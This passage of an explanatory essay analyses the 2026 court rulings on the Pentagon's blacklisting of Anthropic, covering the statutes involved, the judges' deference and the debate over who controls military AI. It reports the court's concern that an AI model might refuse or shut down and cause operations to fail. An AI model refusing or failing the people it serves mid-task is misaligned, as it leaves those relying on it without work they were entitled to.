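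The majority's reading has reasonable textual support, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010. But the reading is too broad. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so a secretary could presumably treat any of them as a supply chain risk. Even an AI trained to refuse illegal orders might qualify, because its maker would have designed it to deny some of its functions. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk.

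### Why the judges disagreed about the same events

The two courts considered different laws but many of the same facts. One of the refusals the government complained about happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem once it heard about it.

The dispute over an operation abroad began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude. News reports connected the question to the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin noted that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use, that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to it, and that the record didn't show what had worried the executive. The majority in Washington thought the episode gave the Pentagon good reason for doubt.

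The courts disagreed largely because they deferred to Hegseth to different degrees. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own product and found none. Katsas and Rao asked whether a defence secretary could reasonably worry that Claude might fail him. The government would find it hard to lose under that test, since nobody can prove that an AI model will always do what its user wants.

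Judges have good reasons to defer on some military questions, because they know little about weapons and a wrong guess could get soldiers killed. They have less reason to defer on motive, which they assess all the time, often from emails and public statements like these. Lin examined the record on motive more closely, and her finding is more convincing on the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The narrower decision to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own systems is a closer call, because a department that wants no limits would have a reason to drop even a polite supplier that insists on them.

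### What remained in force in December 2026

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, from 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Where the risk must come from | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Effect | Blocks that designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it |
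| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

The rulings are compatible. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's view of the 2010 law, according to Bot Mutiny, but held that it didn't control cases under the 2018 law. A civilian agency may therefore use Claude, and a defence contractor may use it in work for other customers, but neither may use it in work for the Pentagon.

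Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Democratic presidents appointed most of the court's active judges, which may also improve Anthropic's chances of a rehearing.

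In the California case, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's final judgment as well. Either case could reach the Supreme Court.

The courts moved much faster than in the telephone records case. Lin suspended the broadest penalties within a month of Trump's post. But the Pentagon could replace Claude without waiting for the courts. In early March it gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and that period ended about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Even if the full court eventually sides with Anthropic, the Pentagon can buy its AI elsewhere.

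No judge has decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous killing, the uses Anthropic objected to. Anthropic could sue because it had lost business, but its lawsuits could only reverse the penalty, not stop those uses. A person whose messages an AI system had secretly searched would struggle to show a court any injury, as people under secret surveillance did before Edward Snowden's leaks.

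### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people alone should determine the future of the armed forces. This is a respectable democratic argument, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI but can't remove Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more practical version of it for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that if it supplies critical AI and keeps control over lawful uses of it, the military can't be sure what it can rely on.

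The worry about reliability is real. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing important operations to fail. If a company could switch off a weapon during a battle because its staff disliked the war, unelected people would be making military decisions.

Anthropic's limits were only terms in a contract. It couldn't enforce them technically or even see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The company wanted to choose what it sold, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Voters' right to control the army doesn't obviously include a right to ruin a company that won't sell on the army's terms.

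"Any lawful use" also sounds more restrictive than it is. Executive branch lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and American law permits much that most voters might dislike, such as the government buying their personal data without a warrant. The government's argument works best when voters know what the armed forces are doing and Congress has set clear limits, and neither was true of military AI in 2026.

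A supplier that refuses can help with the first problem. Because Anthropic objected, Americans learned that their government wanted the right to use AI in ways that one of its main suppliers considered unsafe. The lawsuits also made public some of the emails and memos behind the decision. These disclosures gave other people something to contest. In Washington, 15 groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only brief supporting the government.

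### Four suppliers and one refusal

One company's refusal is a much weaker way to stop the Pentagon than one person's refusal to carry out an order that needs 500 people. The order can fail if any one of them refuses, but a government that needs only one AI supplier can go ahead unless every supplier refuses. Suppose four companies could do the work and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing. All four would refuse about 6% of the time. If seeing Anthropic punished cuts each company's chance of refusing to 20%, all four would refuse less than 0.2% of the time.

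The percentages are invented, but the other companies did step in. Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* quotes Altman telling staff, a few days after OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon, that they might think one military operation good and another bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". Google also signed a deal, which angered some employees, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

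The penalties were also large enough that they could deter other companies from refusing the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if all the penalties stood, and more than 100 business customers told it they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic could afford two simultaneous lawsuits against the government, but a smaller supplier would probably have agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

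A company has a better chance against the government if it makes something nobody else can. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. Within weeks Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly started using it. At the same time, the government was telling two courts that the company couldn't be trusted. Like workers at a bottleneck, Anthropic had leverage as long as the government couldn't replace it.

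A company might lose that leverage even while it is indispensable, because the Defense Production Act exists to make essential suppliers cooperate. It is unclear whether the government could use the Act to make a company retrain a model or drop a contract term. Hegseth raised the idea but never tried it, so no judge has ruled on it.

Congress could settle the original dispute by banning the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans and requiring a person to approve every lethal attack. "Any lawful use" would then exclude the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, and these limits would not depend on any supplier's conscience.
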